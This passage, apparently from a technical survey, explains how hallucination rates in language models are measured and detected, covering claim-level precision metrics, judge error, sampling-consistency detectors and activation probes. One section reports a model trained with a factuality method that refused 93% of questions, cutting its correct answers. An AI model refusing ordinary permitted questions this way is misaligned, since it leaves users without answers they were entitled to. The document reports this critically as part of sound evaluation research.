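A chain of models can also improve a text in some respects if later models still have the original request. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) is the source of a widely repeated result that passing an answer through three models lowers its hallucination score but makes it slightly less accurate. The study used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B Instruct, none of them a base model, on ten topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original prompt and all the earlier answers, so information that one model dropped was still available to the next.

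Across 250 three-model chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, while accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. The hallucination score combines another model's judgment with how closely each claim matches a list of reference facts, so a score of 0.272 doesn't mean that 27.2% of the claims were false.

The order of the models accounts for part of the improvement. The paper's averages imply that GPT-5.3 always came first in the main experiment and Llama always third. For instance, the average for all of Llama's answers equals the average for the third position. The drop could therefore reflect a difference between the two models as well as the benefit of revision.

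Jamshidi and colleagues also tried all six orders. The final scores were:

| Last model | Final hallucination score in the two orders | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.772 and 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |

GPT-5.3 scored about 0.09 lower when it came last than when it came first in the main experiment. The full drop there was 0.15, so revision seems to help, but changing the model may explain around 40% of the improvement.

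Jamshidi and colleagues also tracked individual claims from one answer to the next. The later model corrected 35.2% of them, made 19.4% less false and left 21.3% as unchanged hallucinations. It made 7.3% worse and deleted 11.4%. Another 3.8% were true claims that it removed or distorted, which helps explain why accuracy fell. A single model with access to retrieved documents had a hallucination score of 0.352, higher than the three-model chain's, but it was also more accurate, at 0.815. The paper describes chains of five and seven models but reports results only for two and three.

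Errors can also become harder to detect as they pass from one stage of a system to the next. *The Hallucination Snowball*, a blog post about coding agents, describes an experiment in which Singh and Pawar (2026) inserted 346 false claims into a four-stage system for financial analysis. A later stage might use a false figure in a calculation, and the next might report only the result, leaving out the original figure. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage and 50.9% at the last. According to the post, checking between the first two stages cut the share of errors that survived from 58.4% to 16.2%, while checking only at the end made a difference of 2.3 percentage points.

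## Measuring a hallucination rate by checking claims against sources

A generated paragraph can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single verdict on the whole text loses most of the information. Researchers usually check each atomic claim against a source and calculate factual precision, the percentage of claims that the source supports. The remaining percentage is the hallucination rate per claim. Each step can raise or lower that rate, sometimes by more than the difference between two models.

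### FActScore

Much later work builds on the version that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out. For a text y and a knowledge source C,

f(y) = claims in y that C supports ÷ all claims in y

A model's FActScore is the average, over the prompts it answers, of the fraction of claims in each response that the source supports. The formula is based on the assumptions that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies, checked against English Wikipedia, because they come reasonably close to meeting these conditions.

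They requested biographies of 183 people, from very obscure to very well known, and paid freelancers to correct the list of claims and check each one. This cost about $4 per biography. They tested two instruction-tuned models and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine, but no base model:

| System | Prompts answered | Claims per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
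| text-davinci-003 | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% |

ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. In all three systems, later claims were also less accurate than earlier ones. Min and colleagues suggested that the systems may run out of facts to state and that early errors may lead to more errors.

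The freelancers marked some claims as irrelevant, often because the claims elaborated on an unsupported one. For example, text about Ylona Garcia listed a television series that Wikipedia doesn't connect with her. The claim that the series is a TV show is true but irrelevant to her biography. FActScore counts irrelevant claims as unsupported. Leaving them out would raise the scores to about 49% for text-davinci-003, 65% for ChatGPT and 85% for PerplexityAI.

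### Prompts, length and refusals

A test that uses mostly famous people will give a low hallucination rate because precision depends heavily on how well known the subject is. The wording of the prompt also matters for a base model, which is why Spataru and colleagues used the opening of an encyclopedia article instead of a request.

The sampling rule and the length limit also affect the measured hallucination rate. If a program lets a base model continue past the end-of-text token after writing a biography, claims from the unrelated document that follows also count against the biography. Repetition loops can raise or lower the rate, since a true sentence repeated ten times adds ten supported claims and a false one adds ten errors. Researchers can remove duplicate claims and report repetition separately.

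The next step is to set aside outputs that contain nothing to check. FActScore omits refusals, and ChatGPT refused 14% of prompts. Counting each refusal as zero would lower ChatGPT's score from 58.3% to 50.0%. Omitting refusals probably inflates the score of a model that refuses mainly when the subject is obscure, and it puts base models, which rarely refuse, at a disadvantage.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from short factual questions. After a model was trained with KnowRL, a method meant to reduce hallucination, its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. But the trained model refused 93% of the 500 questions, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

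Measured precision can depend even more on how researchers treat answers without checkable claims. A model trained with another method, FAITH, gave mostly one-word answers to requests for longer factual text. Its precision was 10% when Amatya and colleagues scored answers without claims as zero, and 78% when they left those answers out.

### Splitting text into claims

Min and colleagues used text-davinci-003 to split sentences into claims. People then revised the claims, dividing them further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%, so the automatic splits were more often too fine than too coarse. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) found the same tendency in ChatGPT, which produced more claims than human annotators for 48 of 277 sentences and fewer for 18.

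OpenAI has withdrawn text-davinci-003, so current versions of FActScore, such as the open-source *OpenFActScore* (2025), need a different model to split text into claims. Changing this model can greatly change the number of claims counted. Spataru and colleagues used Llama 2 70B Chat and counted 58 claims per biography in text-davinci-003's output, while Min and colleagues had counted 28 in a similar set of 500 biographies. Longer outputs may explain some of the difference.

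Splitting text into claims too finely can bias the rate either way. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives an example in which one description of Longwood House becomes four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The first claim is almost impossible to get wrong, so including it raises precision. But if the house were not a museum, the other three claims would all be false, and a single mistake would be counted three times.

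Splitting text into claims too coarsely makes precision look higher than it is. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that judges accepted compound claims when the evidence supported only part of them. A splitter can also change a claim's meaning. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that if the splitter replaces a wrong birth date with the right one, the text gets credit for a fact it didn't contain.

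Such changes seem to be rare. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 automatically split claims, of which only one misrepresented the original text. Another 13 made no sense without the surrounding sentences. Repeatability is a bigger problem. When Amatya and colleagues ran the same extraction twice, it returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses.

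Each claim also has to make sense by itself. A checker can't verify "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without knowing which film, and will probably reject it even if it is true. SAFE, a method Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a step that rewrites such claims to include the missing names. SAFE then removes claims that seem irrelevant to the prompt, but Song and colleagues found that this also removes some relevant, checkable claims.

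VeriScore extracts claims from each sentence, reading up to three sentences before it and one after so that it can fill in names. It skips opinions, advice and fiction, which is useful for base models because their continuations often mix fact with fiction. In GPT-4's output, it found about two checkable claims per sentence in biographies, but only three per 100 sentences in stories. Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. But in a sample of 300 claims VeriScore had extracted, Amatya and colleagues' two annotators agreed that 24 were not claims.

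Splitting text into smaller claims doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small fact-checking model, found no consistent gain in accuracy from splitting, which took two to four times as much computation. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each smaller claim came with its own evidence, and otherwise sometimes made verdicts worse. Even so, measuring a rate per claim requires some way of counting claims.

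### Finding evidence

FActScore checks claims against the subject's Wikipedia page, which omits many true details. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's page doesn't mention the director, so FActScore rejects the claim, even though the film's page confirms it.

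Suppose a biography contains 20 claims. The person's Wikipedia page supports 13 of them, and a wider search supports three more. Precision is 13 ÷ 20 = 65% against the page alone and 16 ÷ 20 = 80% with the search included, so the hallucination rate falls from 35% to 20% without any change to the text.

Min and colleagues thought this effect was small. When they searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about obscure people, they found support for only three. Amatya and colleagues found a much larger effect in biographies written by versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Checking against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 percentage points and changed the ranking of the training methods.

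Searching more widely can also lead to errors. SAFE sends five Google queries per claim and reads short extracts from the results. It wrongly rejected the claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations after its searches kept returning the same extract, which said that the film had "75 wins & 50 nominations" across all awards.

BAFE, the method introduced in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, combines the two approaches, running a single Google search only for claims that a Wikipedia page doesn't support. The researchers compared it with FActScore and SAFE on 786 claims from 18 biographies by three instruction-tuned models. Three people with full internet access labeled every claim, and the majority decided:

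| Method | Agreement with human majority | Cost per biography | Time per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

BAFE's developers ran this comparison themselves, and BAFE's lead over SAFE is 38 claims. The human labels also put FActScore at a disadvantage, because it checks claims only against Wikipedia, while the annotators could use any website. But BAFE's first stage closely follows FActScore, so the results suggest that one extra search for each rejected claim corrects many errors.

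The date of the check also matters. A statement about a company's chief executive can be true when developers collect the model's training text but false by the time someone checks it. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) found that 46% of the questions in their Japanese benchmark had answers that could change over time, so they give the judge a reference date for each claim.

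### Unsupported claims and false claims

Failing to find support for a claim doesn't prove it false. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with Google results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. Because so few claims were contradicted, their metric, VeriScore, counts both contradicted and undecided claims as "unsupported".

Counting undecided claims as hallucinations can more than double the measured rate. In Niwa and colleagues' benchmark, where checking cost about $7.50 per claim, annotators found support for 929 claims, evidence against 250, and not enough information to decide on 559. The hallucination rate is 21% if the undecided claims are excluded and 47% if they are counted as hallucinations.

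*LLMpedia* (2026), which has a language model write an encyclopedia from memory, separates false claims from claims it can't confirm. Its judge may reject a claim only if the evidence contradicts it, for example by giving a founding date of 1920 where the claim has 1850. A later paper with nearly the same title, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), reports an audit of 20,092 claims. As the articles moved to more obscure subjects, the share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94% to 56%, while the share shown to be false stayed below 2%.

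The audit can't establish the paper's conclusion that the model wasn't stating more falsehoods about obscure subjects. Nearly all the increase was in claims that nobody could verify, and an invented detail about an obscure person is the kind of claim that no source contradicts. The confirmed falsehoods give a minimum hallucination rate, and adding the unverifiable claims gives a maximum.

### How the judge's mistakes affect the rate

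Most studies use a language model to decide whether the evidence supports a claim. These models do badly when they rely on memory instead of evidence. When Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge text-davinci-003's claims without any sources, it estimated precision at 82%, while human checkers put it at 42.5%. With passages from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's estimate was 48%.

A model used to check claims sometimes relies on its own assumptions even when it has the relevant evidence. A Llama-based judge accepted a claim that Samuel Oboh was Nigerian, apparently because of his name, even though the relevant passage described him as a Canadian architect.

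Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Let p be the true precision, a the share of true claims that the judge accepts, and b the share of false claims that it accepts. *EAVer* (2026) calls b the false support rate. Then

measured precision = a × p + b × (1 − p)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones:

| True precision | Measured precision |
|---|---|
| 20% | 34% |
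| 60% | 62% |
| 95% | 86.5% |

When 60% of a model's claims are supported, the estimated hallucination rate is almost right, even though the judge gets 14% of individual claims wrong. When 95% are supported, the same judge reports a hallucination rate of 13.5% instead of the true 5%. The judge's errors also shrink the differences between models, because they lower the scores of good models and raise those of bad ones.

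Min and colleagues' results show a similar effect. One of their automatic methods accepted a claim only if both the Llama-based judge and a separate statistical test accepted it. Its estimate was within 1.4 percentage points of the human score for text-davinci-003, but 9.9 points below the human score for PerplexityAI.

More recent judges still make many mistakes. Amatya and colleagues had two annotators check VeriScore's verdicts. Where the annotators agreed with each other, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. For biographies by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without extra training, VeriScore measured a precision of 35%. If the same accuracy rates apply to those biographies, the true precision would be about 0.97 × 35% + 0.35 × 65% = 57%.

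Different judges can also give very different rates for the same text. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) checked 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool against the comments the tool had retrieved. The MiniCheck model found no support for 28.8% of the claims, and a general-purpose language model found none for 11.0%, but only 8.7% failed both checks. Both judges ranked finance as the worst topic, so comparisons may be more reliable than the rates themselves, provided the evidence stays the same.

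The data used to test judges also contains errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous cases. In one ambiguous case, whether the source supported the statement depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine judges.

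An average can also hide the most serious mistakes. Niwa and colleagues found that all six language models they tested as judges were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supplementary details. Only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, so overall accuracy mostly reflected how well the judges did on the other claims.

### Measuring detail as well as precision

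A text that makes one safe claim can have perfect precision. SAFE therefore uses a measure called F1@K, which also rewards a text for containing enough correct claims. If S is the number of supported claims and N the number of unsupported ones,

precision P = S ÷ (S + N)

recall R = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1@K = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains that no one can list every fact a good answer should contain, so K stands for the number of supported claims a reader would want. VeriScore applies F1@K to checkable claims only. It sets K to the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers, which was 26 for biographies in Song and colleagues' study. With K = 26, some made-up biographies would score:

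| Biography | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 5 | 5 | 100% | 0.32 |
| The 20-claim example, Wikipedia page only | 20 | 13 | 65% | 0.57 |
| The 20-claim example, with wider search | 20 | 16 | 80% | 0.70 |
| Longer | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.73 |

The longer biography has 16 unsupported claims but still scores higher on F1@K than the 20-claim biography, which has four. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favors long outputs. It can work for comparing how useful answers are, but it is a poor test of whether accuracy declines with length, because added detail can offset added errors.

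Studies also choose K differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the judge and sets K to the median number of *supported* claims, which is lower than the median number of all claims. Even within one study, K depends on which models are included. When Amatya and colleagues added one more model's biographies to the pool, K rose from 20 to 23, and the only significant F1@K improvement from any training method on full-length biographies disappeared.

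Precision and F1@K both give credit for true claims even when they are irrelevant. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model generated a statement that it had no information about him, followed by a description of what garden designers do. Most of the claims were true, so the response got a high factuality score even though it contained no facts about Suarez. A base model's score would rise in the same way if its text drifted to a better-known subject. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points in biographies, though Amatya and colleagues found that the filter often removed relevant claims too.

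### Precision at different points in a text

To see where errors occur, researchers can keep the claims in order, divide them into equal groups, and calculate precision for each group. Suppose the claims in the 20-claim biography fall like this:

| Claims | Supported by the Wikipedia page | Supported only by wider search | Precision, page only | Precision, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
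| 5–8 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 100% |
| 9–12 | 3 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 17–20 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 50% |

Precision falls by 75 percentage points against the Wikipedia page but by only 50 with the wider search. In this example, part of the apparent decline occurs because later details are more obscure and the page leaves out some true ones. A study that checks claims against a single page could therefore exaggerate how much accuracy falls over a text.

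Each group here has only four claims, so one verdict changes its precision by 25 points. If the claims were independent, the standard error for n claims with precision p would be

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

which is also 25 points when p is 50% and n is 4. A curve from one biography is thus mostly noise. Spataru and colleagues' 500 Llama 2 70B biographies, with 44 claims each on average, would put about 4,400 claims in each fifth and reduce the standard error to less than one point. The real uncertainty is larger, because claims about the same person tend to be right or wrong together. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole biographies instead of single claims.

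Evaluators can group claims by their relative or absolute position in a text. Relative position mixes early and late material, because the last fifth of a ten-claim text is claims 9 and 10, while the last fifth of a 100-claim text is claims 81 to 100. With absolute position, only long texts contribute to the later groups. If a model writes more about famous people, those groups will contain easier subjects, and the decline in accuracy will look smaller than it is. Comparing early and late claims only within texts that reach the same minimum length avoids this problem but excludes shorter texts.

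## Detecting hallucination without a source to check against

Checking claims against sources is slow, and impossible when no source covers them. Some detectors therefore use only the model. Many of these rely on the idea that a model will repeat a learned fact in most of the texts it generates on a subject, while invented details will vary between them.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", it may spread its probability over many professions, so each sample could name a different one.

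This approach suits base models, at least for single facts, because the share of their samples that agree on a short answer is close to the chance that the answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues expect this to hold when the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Most tests of these detectors use instruction-tuned models, for which agreement is a less reliable guide to correctness. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that formatting the prompt as a chat made calibration even worse, on average, across six of these models.

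### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT starts with the text to be checked and samples 20 more texts from the same prompt at a temperature of 1. It then compares each sentence of the original with each sample. In the most accurate version, a language model reads one sample at a time and answers whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. With N samples, the score of sentence i is the average of these values:

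S(i) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) ÷ N

A sentence that 15 of the 20 samples don't support scores 0.75. Versions that need less compute replace the language model with a smaller one trained to recognize contradictions, or look for the word in the sentence that appears least often in the samples.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by the instruction-tuned text-davinci-003. Nearly all were biographies, and they averaged 185 tokens. Annotators judged 27.0% of the 1,908 sentences accurate, 33.1% slightly wrong and 39.9% badly wrong. In 32 passages, they judged every sentence badly wrong. One wrong detail is enough to make a sentence inaccurate, so the 73% of sentences judged inaccurate isn't comparable with a hallucination rate per claim.

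The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes a detector's precision across all thresholds. A random detector's score equals the percentage of sentences in the class being detected, so it already gets 73 for inaccurate sentences.

| Detector | Inaccurate sentences | Badly wrong sentences, without the 32 passages | Accurate sentences | Correlation with human scores for whole passages |
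|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 | – |
| Average surprise of the sentence's tokens | 83.2 | 38.9 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| Surprise of its least likely token | 87.5 | 35.9 | 50.5 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT, rarest word | 85.6 | 41.0 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction model | 92.5 | 45.2 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT, language model | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 | 0.78 |

Token probabilities from text-davinci-003 itself contain some information about accuracy, but comparing samples worked better. When Manakul and colleagues used probabilities from the base model LLaMA-30B instead, the average surprise of a sentence's tokens scored 75.4 for finding inaccurate sentences, and OPT-30B was close to chance. Another model's token probabilities are therefore a poor way to check text saved from GPT-3.

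The researchers also replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article. The score for detecting inaccurate sentences barely changed, from 93.4 to 93.6, but the score for detecting badly wrong ones rose from 53.2 to 65.3.

### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures how much answers vary in meaning rather than wording. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar and colleagues) developed it into a test for confabulations, defined narrowly as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

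The program samples several answers to a question, usually ten, and sorts them into groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, given the question. The probability of a group c is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, and semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c), summing over the groups

If the token probabilities aren't available, P(c) is the share of samples in the group. Suppose a program asks ten times where a minor poet was born, and six answers mean Lisbon, three Porto and one Madrid. Then

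SE = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 ≈ 1.30 bits

or 0.90 with the natural logarithms that the paper uses. This is the same uncertainty as a choice among about 2.5 equally likely cities. If all ten answers meant Lisbon, the entropy would be zero. If they named ten different cities, it would be 3.32 bits. An entropy based on wording would also be 3.32 bits for ten answers that all meant Lisbon but put it differently.

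Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six instruction-tuned models. They report AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on wording.

### From short answers to paragraphs

Semantic entropy is harder to apply to a biography. If a program resamples the next sentence, one version may describe the person's family and another their career. The samples then differ because many topics could come next, not because of uncertainty about the facts.

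To detect hallucinations in a paragraph, Farquhar and colleagues turn its claims into questions. A language model splits the paragraph into claims and, for each one, writes six questions that the claim could answer. The original model answers each question three times. The program calculates the semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim, then averages it over the six questions. Each claim needs 18 new answers, so a biography with 44 claims, the average for Llama 2 70B, would need 792.

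In GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The test covered only 150 claims, 45 of which were false. The researchers found that most of the method's errors came from badly targeted questions.

Checking whether whole sampled responses entail each claim is simpler than writing questions, and may work at least as well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* compared several detectors on long answers and generally got the best results with this method, which resembles SelfCheckGPT but checks claims instead of sentences. Inaccurate sentences were harder to detect than inaccurate claims.

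Comparing samples can also help with long text from base models. Spataru and colleagues tested a rule that stops generation when samples disagree, and it kept the more accurate part of Llama 2 70B's biographies.

### When agreement misleads

If a model gives the same false answer every time, as it may with a popular misconception, semantic entropy is zero no matter how many samples the program takes. *DECK* (2026) separates these "entrenched" errors from confabulations by measuring both how consistent an answer is and how probable its tokens are. It proposes labeling each claim in a long text this way but tests the method only on short answers.

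True answers can also look unreliable. When Llama 2 70B Chat was asked for the launch date of BSkyB's digital television service, some samples gave 1998 and others October 1, 1998. Both were right, but the program put them in separate groups and flagged the answer as a confabulation.

True details often vary between samples of open-ended text because they are optional. If a model mentions an actor's first school in only four of 20 biographies, SelfCheckGPT may give the sentence naming it a score of 0.8 even if the school is correct. We expect this to happen most with the minor details that tend to come later in a text.

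Each extra sample adds as much generation time as the original text, unless the samples run in parallel. Checking each sentence of an eight-sentence passage against 20 samples requires 160 comparisons. Manakul and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first few samples. With four samples instead of 20, the correlation with human scores fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

### Response length as a detector

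*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluated these detectors on short answers from two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Earlier studies had often decided which answers were wrong by using ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. An answer counted as a hallucination if its score was below 0.3. If the reference is one word and a correct answer of n words contains it, the score is

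2 ÷ (n + 1)

Any correct answer of six or more words therefore fails. For example, a 12-word sentence that correctly dates *Pride and Prejudice* to 1813 scores 0.15. With labels like these, a detector can do well just by giving long answers a high risk score.

The researchers replaced ROUGE with a language model that judged whether each answer was correct. For Mistral's answers to one set of questions, the AUROC of perplexity, a detector based on token probabilities, fell from 0.85 to 0.58. This is a 31% drop from the original score, but the paper reports it as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score.

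Answer length still helped identify wrong answers even with the better labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer. The table compares average AUROC over three sets of questions. The prompts included either five example answers or none. EigenScore detects hallucinations by measuring how much a model's internal activations vary between samples.

| Model and prompt | Semantic entropy | EigenScore | Perplexity | Length of one answer | Average length of ten samples |
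|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with examples | 0.773 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.671 | 0.721 |
| Llama, no examples | 0.760 | 0.686 | 0.725 | 0.643 | 0.680 |
| Mistral, with examples | 0.732 | 0.694 | 0.635 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| Mistral, no examples | 0.712 | 0.656 | 0.570 | 0.644 | 0.645 |

Average length often came close to EigenScore and beat perplexity on Mistral's answers. Semantic entropy was ahead of length on average in all four rows, so the paper's claim that length rivals or exceeds it holds only for some individual sets of questions. EigenScore's correlation with length was above 0.8 for both models, so the score may largely measure length.

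### Length and position in long texts

This problem could be worse in long texts. The chance of at least one error grows with length, so a detector that classifies texts by whether they contain any hallucination could classify many correctly by counting words.

Checking individual claims avoids this, but a claim's position in the text can then affect the results. Suppose 60% of the claims in the first half of a text are true, but only 40% in the second half. A program that rates every claim in the second half as riskier has an AUROC of 0.60 without using the content of any claim. Disagreement between samples may also rise toward the end just because later details are more often optional. To show that a detector does more than track position, researchers would have to compare true and false claims from the same part of a text.

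When a base model gets stuck in a loop, repetition raises the repeated sentence's probability, so a detector based on token probabilities would rate later copies of a false sentence as more reliable than the original.

Some detectors for long reasoning also take a shortcut by relying partly on the final answer. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) replaced the final answer in models' written reasoning with the correct one and left the rest unchanged. This greatly changed how well several detectors could tell sound reasoning from unsound.

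### Detectors that read internal activations

As a model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses them to predict whether the token belongs to a hallucination. The simplest kind calculates

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations at one layer, and the weights w and the constant b come from training on labeled examples. The probe runs while the model writes and needs no extra samples.

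Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes on long answers from instruction-tuned models. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labeled the names, dates, citations and similar details in each answer as supported or not. For Llama 3.3 70B, the results were:

| Detector | AUROC, long answers | False details caught when 10% of true ones are flagged | AUROC, short trivia answers |
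|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| Probe with small trained additions to the model | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

In a text with 100 details, 20 of them false, the best probe would catch about 14 of the false ones and wrongly flag eight of the true ones. The labels were also imperfect. In a test with planted errors, the labeling process found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The main comparison has no baseline for position, so it's unclear how much of the probes' advantage comes from later details being less accurate.

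Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found that many reported successes came from flawed tests. They compared 22 detectors across 12 instruction-tuned models and six datasets. Four of the datasets put the correct and the hallucinated answer in the prompt, so a detector could score well by picking up differences in wording. On HaluBench, one of the two datasets without this flaw, two probes trained on labeled examples reached an AUROC of about 0.91, while detectors that used no labels were close to chance. On the other, RAGTruth, where models answer from retrieved documents, every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57. This may be because departing from a document leaves different traces than lacking knowledge does.

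A probe that reads only one token, such as the last, can miss an error elsewhere in a long answer. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) designed a detector that computes features for every token and keeps each feature's highest value across the answer, so a false date in the middle can affect the final score as much as one at the end. The detector outperformed probes that read a fixed position on long answers from two models. In tests on short answers, it added a median of 0.5% to the response time, whereas a detector that combined activations with repeated sampling took 7 to 34 times as long. The short-answer tests included the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is some evidence that base models' activations also contain signs of error.

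Probes may be useful for text that GPT-3 wrote before OpenAI withdrew the model. When Obeso and colleagues ran a probe and its host model on text written by a different model, the probe's AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on the host's own text. All five models in that test were instruction-tuned, so the method would first have to be tested on labeled text from a base model.

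## Comparing hallucination rates across models

Probes and other detectors flag individual claims, but to choose between models we need a hallucination rate for each model. These rates are comparable only if researchers measured them under similar conditions. A model with 15% false claims may be no less reliable than one with 10% if it wrote about more obscure people or attempted questions the other model declined.

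### Keeping the conditions equal

In a fair comparison, every model writes about the same subjects at the same length, under comparable sampling rules. Researchers check all the outputs against the same source, use the same judge, and treat abstentions the same way. Each of these conditions can matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o's precision fell by 4 percentage points when its biographies grew from 100 to 500 words. A different sampling rule cut Megatron-Turing 530B's named-entity error by 12 points. Checking against one Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered the measured precision of Llama biographies by about 20 points.

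At the same temperature, a base model's output tends to be more random than that of its instruction-tuned version, because instruction tuning lowers a model's entropy. Testing each model at several temperatures shows how much of a difference in hallucination rates comes from this.

Identical prompts can also make a comparison unfair, because a base model may continue "Tell me about Marie Curie" with a second request instead of a biography. Researchers therefore give base models the opening of an article, or a few example questions and answers followed by the real question.

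These formats also affect the result, because a model is less likely to abstain when continuing an article than when answering a chat prompt. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3's share of true answers nearly tripled with a prompt that led it to give more non-committal replies. One reasonable procedure is to choose the best prompt for each model on one set of subjects and compare the models on another. Also running the instruction-tuned model on the base model's prompt would show how much the format contributes to the difference.

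### FACTOR: comparing probabilities

*Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of these problems because it doesn't have the model generate text. Its test, FACTOR, gives a base model the beginning of a document and four versions of the next sentence, of which only the original is true. One document describes a man named Donne, who became the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands in 1982. In the true version, he completed his term and became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985. False versions change the year to 1987 or say he declined the position.

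For a continuation c of |c| tokens after the text t, the score is the average log probability per token:

score(c) = log P(c | t) ÷ |c|

The model passes if the true sentence has the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps a sentence from losing just because it is longer.

Text-davinci-003 wrote the false versions, and Muhlgay and colleagues filtered out those that didn't contradict the original or that read badly. In a manual check, about 98% of the remaining versions were false. Between 13% and 16% were inconsistent with themselves or the preceding text, so a model could reject those without having learned the fact.

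Base models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 110 million to 66 billion parameters, scored at most 58.0% on Wikipedia, 68.1% on news and 55.9% on expert answers when tested on documents outside their training data. OPT models scored highest on news and GPT-Neo models on Wikipedia, probably because their training text differed.

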